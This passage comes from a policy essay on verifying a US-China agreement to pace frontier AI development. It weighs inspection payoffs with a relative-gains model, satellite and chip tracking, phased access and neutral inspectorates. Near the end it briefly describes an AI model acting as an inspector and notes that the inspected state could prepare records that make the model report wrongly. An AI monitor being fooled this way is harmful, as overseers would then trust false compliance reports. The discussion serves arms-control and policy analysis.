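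IFP's case is more technical. IFP was responding to a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter didn't define those tools or argue that inspections would favor the United States. IFP argued for building them because, without better verification, governments could check only crude limits, so pacing AI development might in practice mean pausing it. It noted that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology.

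IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to start discussing which verification methods each side would accept, and whether they would audit each other or bring in a third party. It also wants American intelligence agencies to watch China without waiting for an agreement, by recruiting sources among Chinese regulators and laboratory executives and tracking where China has large numbers of chips and what it uses them for. IFP's reasons are that inspections of declared sites mean little if there may be large undeclared ones, and that a crisis could force the two governments to make a deal before better methods are ready.

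Amodei also considers verification essential, but he puts an agreement with China last among his three steps. The first two are outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and common limits among companies in democracies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. A few weeks later he said he would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. That position is softer, but nobody can yet meet its condition.

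Anthropic doubts that trust would be enough. In a passage quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. The leader therefore has a reason to want inspections, but the ease of hiding training runs also suggests that inspectors could miss a violation.

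### Adding the value of watching to the payoffs

In the earlier example with a small leak, the deal was worth 9.7 to the leader and 11 to the follower. Under Grieco's formula, in which k measures how much a state minds a gap between its own payoff and its rival's, the leader accepted up to a k of about 7.5. Now suppose that watching the other side is worth 3 to the leader and 1 to the follower. The payoffs rise to 12.7 and 12, and the leader's utility becomes

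12.7 − k(12 − 12.7) = 12.7 + 0.7k

This is positive for any k. The leader now gains more than its rivals, so the more it cares about relative gains, the more it likes the deal.

The 3 for watching can cover only what the leader learns beyond whether its rival is complying, such as how many working chips China has, and only what it couldn't learn any other way. The original payoffs already included 10 for mutual restraint, which is worth that much only if each side has some assurance that the other is complying. Counting that assurance again under "watching" would inflate the result.

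The table shows how the results change under different assumptions. The last row compares the deal with a future in which the lead keeps growing. That future is worth 3 to the leader and −3 to the follower.

| Assumption | Payoffs (leader, follower) | Leader accepts if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| Watching is worth 3 to the leader and 1 to the follower | 12.7, 12 | no limit |
| The leader already knows most of it (1 and 1) | 10.7, 12 | 8.2 |
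| The follower learns more than the leader (1 and 3) | 10.7, 14 | 3.2 |
| Watching is worth 3 and 1, but the leak is large | 11, 17 | 1.8 |
| Watching is worth 3 and 1, but the lead would keep growing without a deal | 12.7, 12 | 1.8 |

With the small leak, the objection disappears at every k only if watching is worth at least 1.3 more to the leader than to the follower. With the large leak, it has to be worth 8 more, which is hard to believe when restraint itself is worth only 10. Watching can therefore make up for the small leak from a well-designed inspection, but not for the large leak from a bad one.

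If the follower learns more from inspections than the leader does, the leader is less willing to sign than it would be if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. Whether the reply works therefore depends on how much each side still has to learn about the other.

### What the leader can see without inspectors

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" is a good example of a country assuming the worst about a rival it couldn't see. But the United States then learned from satellite photographs that it was ahead, without Soviet inspectors visiting any American base.

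The largest AI data centers are also visible from above, and they give off a lot of heat. IFP recommends finding them with satellite pictures and infrared sensors, along with intercepted communications and human sources. American companies design many of the chips China uses, which gives the United States another advantage it didn't have with Soviet missiles. If chipmakers kept track of their customers, as IFP proposes, officials could estimate China's stock of chips from sales records and add an allowance for smuggling.

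Washington could therefore learn much of what a chip count would show without admitting anyone to an American data center. This seriously weakens the reply, because Washington would have partial knowledge of its rivals even without inspection, and the 3 in the example could easily be 1.

However, satellites can't show what the chips are doing, and they may be pointed at the wrong country. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips rented through a cloud service in Thailand. A satellite count of data centers in China would have missed that training run. An American inspector in China would have missed it too, unless the treaty also covered rented chips abroad.

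Inspections and intelligence are more useful together than separately. If China declares 20 large sites and a satellite finds a twenty-first, American officials have evidence of a violation. Without the declaration, the satellite image would show only that the building exists. A treaty that required declarations and only a few visits could therefore give the leader much of the benefit of watching its rivals while giving the follower's inspectors fewer chances to learn from the leader.

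### Which side is more open

The CIA argued in 1951 that the United States would gain more than the Soviets from a simple count of forces, because the Soviets already knew so much about America. The same is partly true of AI. American companies describe their data centers to investors and local planning boards, and their executives testify to Congress. IFP wants these companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research. It thinks companies in both countries already understand most industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

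China is more open with its models, since American engineers can download Kimi K3 and study it. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, and Chhabra told the Senate that since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted countries. A Chinese engineer would therefore gain much more from an inspection of Claude than an American engineer would from an inspection of Kimi.

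How much each side learns from inspections depends on what the inspectors look at. If they count chips and search for hidden sites, the leader probably learns more. If they examine models or training code, the follower probably learns more and also picks up know-how. The argument that the leader gains by watching its rivals is therefore strongest for the narrower inspections, which also leak the least.

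### What China wants to see

Chinese state media has asked for a closer look at American companies. Before the September talks, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a post that many observers took as a list of conditions. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the broadcaster's demand that Washington first prove any rules are equally effective against American companies, and that it consider investigating companies such as Anthropic and submitting them to third-party audits. The broadcaster also asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition.

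The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, suggests that China is interested because its leaders probably believe they have their own developers under control and worry more about an American company releasing a dangerous model in a hurry. If so, watching the leader might be worth 3 or more to the follower, instead of the 1 in the example. China would also be more willing to accept inspectors in return, although the leader would then lose its advantage from watching.

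The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao writes that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve soon, because verification is difficult and trust is lacking. He would start with less sensitive subjects. His argument appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

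In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University makes an argument close to the American one for watching. He writes that each side invests faster in military AI because it fears falling behind, and that even the winner of the race may lose its security. But he thinks fear is only part of the explanation, because both countries also want to use the technology to change the balance in their favor. If he is right, seeing each other more clearly would slow the race less than advocates of watching hope.

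Qi favors two measures that don't require inspectors. One is "limited two-way transparency", which could eventually include some sharing of testing practices and safety information. The other is a channel for finding out whether a dangerous AI incident is real, faked or spreading. Each side would quickly report the time of the incident, the sector affected, how sure it was of the cause, and what it had done to contain the incident.

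American statements about the lead give China more reason to distrust inspection. Amodei wrote in September that his proposed restrictions would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The two aims can be consistent, since a longer lead gives the leader more time to be careful. But a Chinese official who hears both has reason to wonder whether the inspectors will serve cooperation or help hold China back.

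### Why the follower might refuse

Inspectors could also expose how China gets its chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China buys many advanced chips legally but also uses smuggling networks, and that some Chinese companies order from foreign chip factories through shell companies to hide their identity. An inspector who copied a chip's serial number might be able to trace it to its first buyer. Washington could then close that route, and China would lose future supplies because it had admitted the inspector.

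Suppose this exposure lowers the follower's payoff by 5, from 12 to 7, while the leader still gets 12.7. The follower then refuses if its own k is above about 1.2. If it also expects to catch up without a deal, as in the earlier table, it refuses if k is above about 0.3. The leader likes this deal more than ever, but the same facts that make watching valuable to one side can lead the other to reject the inspection.

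The United States could promise not to use the inspectors' findings to enforce export controls, but Beijing might not believe the promise and Congress might not allow it. An easier solution is to let inspectors confirm the total number of chips without recording serial numbers that could be traced to a seller, for instance by putting new tags on the chips. Inspectors would then find it harder to notice chips missing from the original supply.

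What the follower learns about the leader could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if China thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If inspectors reported that the American lead was larger than China had believed, their report would not necessarily ease tensions.

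### Ways to balance an unequal exchange

Negotiators could make the exchange more even by opening access in phases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about AI incidents, some of it already public, and gradually adding more. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would add technical exchanges on how to test and contain models, without binding limits at first. Both spoke at the October event that China Daily covered. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked there whether arms control was the right framework at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no." He preferred standards and guidelines, partly because negotiators lack the data that arms control would need.

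The two sides might begin inspections by counting chips at two sites each, and install power sensors only after experts had checked what information the first visits leaked. The leader could stop after any phase, which would limit its further risk to roughly that of the next phase. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an encouraging precedent. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site before their governments settled the rules for regular measurements.

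Phased access applies the same rules to both sides at each step, but the order of the steps favors one side, because chip counts expose the follower more and safety tests of unreleased models expose the leader more. If chip counts come first and the leader stops there, the follower has exposed itself and learned little in return. The two sides could instead allow both in the same phase, with chip counts in China and safety tests in America. That exchange might be equal in value, but the two countries would no longer undergo the same inspections.

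A neutral inspectorate would preserve equal treatment best, because both states would face the same inspectors and receive the same short report. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that a body that doesn't belong to one group of countries should have the power to certify the most dangerous AI systems and restrict them if necessary. The United Nations would work alongside regional organizations and independent assessors.

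The drawback is that neither side would see much of the other. If the inspectorate leaked nothing and watching through its reports were worth only 0.5 to each side, both payoffs would be 10.5, and the leader would accept at any k. But it would accept because nothing leaked, and most of the special value of watching would be lost too, so a leader that wanted inspections mainly to study its rival would learn less than it hoped.

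IFP describes using an AI model as the inspector so that human inspectors don't learn too much. The model would read the sensitive records, report only whether the state had complied, and then have its memory wiped. The inspected state might prepare records that cause the model to report wrongly. Both governments would also have to agree on which model to trust, when the best ones come from the two countries under inspection.

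The follower could instead compensate the leader with concessions on other matters. In the row of the table where the follower learns more, the leader's payoff is 10.7 and the follower's is 14. If China gave up something worth 1.65 to each side, such as copying American models through distillation, both would get 12.35 and k would no longer matter. If China's exposure were the larger problem, the United States would have to compensate China, most obviously with chips. But Amodei and IFP both want to tighten chip controls, and negotiators kept those controls out of the September proposal on incident alerts.

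Concessions can make the whole bargain unequal while the inspection rules stay the same for both sides. Each government could then defend the treaty at home by pointing to identical rules. Allowing more American visits to China than Chinese visits to America would be harder to reconcile with China's demand that rules bind American companies equally. Washington may still have some leverage. Bessent said in May that the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

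All of these arrangements take time to negotiate. *The Scramble*, an essay on how Washington and Beijing might come to pace AI development, predicts that the first decisions will come in an emergency, without years to set up a technical bureaucracy. IFP thinks a reliable agreement made today would probably need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Inspections arranged in such a hurry would probably leak more information, and the United States might then lose more than it gained from watching China.
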